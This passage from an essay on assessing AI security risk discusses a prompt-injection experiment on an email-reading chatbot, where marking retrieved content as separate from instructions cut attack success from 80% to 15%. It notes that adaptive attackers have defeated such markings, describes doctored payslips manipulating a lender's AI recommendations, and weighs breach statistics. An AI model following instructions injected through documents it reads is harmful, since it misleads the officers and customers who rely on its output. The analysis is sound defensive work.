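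The researchers tried this on an experimental chatbot that read customers' emails, running 50 hostile prompts three times each. After they cleaned the retrieved documents and marked them as separate from the system's instructions, the attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and the risk score fell from 20 to 10. The 15% figure must be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs would be 22.5 successful attacks.

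This is useful evidence that an inexpensive assessment can find a serious weakness and lead to a fix. But it comes from one chatbot, built on a small 2024 model, and the researchers don't report letting attackers adapt to the new defences. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against similar markings, which suggests that the true risk may be much higher. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also accept that different analysts might give different scores.

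STRIDE-AI lists the manipulation of users as a threat, but its impact scale is based on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the experiment measured only the chatbot's output. At the lender, STRIDE-AI would probably identify the doctored payslip and help engineers make it succeed less often. It wouldn't show how many of the remaining bad recommendations the officers approve, or who ends up with the debt.

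### Should ordinary security come first?

The strongest sceptical argument is that ordinary security failures still cause most losses, so an organisation should fix those before it pays for anything more elaborate. Much of the incident data supports this. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* analysed about 12,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers most often got in with stolen credentials (22%) or by exploiting software vulnerabilities (20%), both of which have well-known remedies.

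AI systems seem to have the same weaknesses. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, and 13% of them reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, but it is a strong reason to add them. The sceptic can also point out that in 2026 a misconfigured test environment led to Anthropic's three breaches, and that OWASP ranked prompt injection first despite few recorded incidents.

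Counting money lost instead of breaches gives a different result. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024*, published in April 2025, recorded losses of $16.6 billion, about 83% of them from fraud. Criminals who impersonated managers or suppliers to get businesses to pay them took about $2.8 billion. Reported ransomware losses were only about $12.5 million, although that figure excludes lost business and many victims who never told the FBI. Even in Verizon's data, about 60% of breaches involved a human element, such as falling for a trick or making a mistake.

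So deceiving people is already a common way to cause a loss. We can learn little about AI systems in particular from these figures, and we can't use them to determine how common manipulated recommendations are, since victims may not notice the manipulation.

The sceptic is right that a lender without multi-factor authentication should add it before holding workshops. The lender should do such basic work promptly, but that is no reason to postpone everything else until the technology is secure, which may never happen. The IT department can install patches while the fraud team phones employers and tests the queue with a few doctored payslips.
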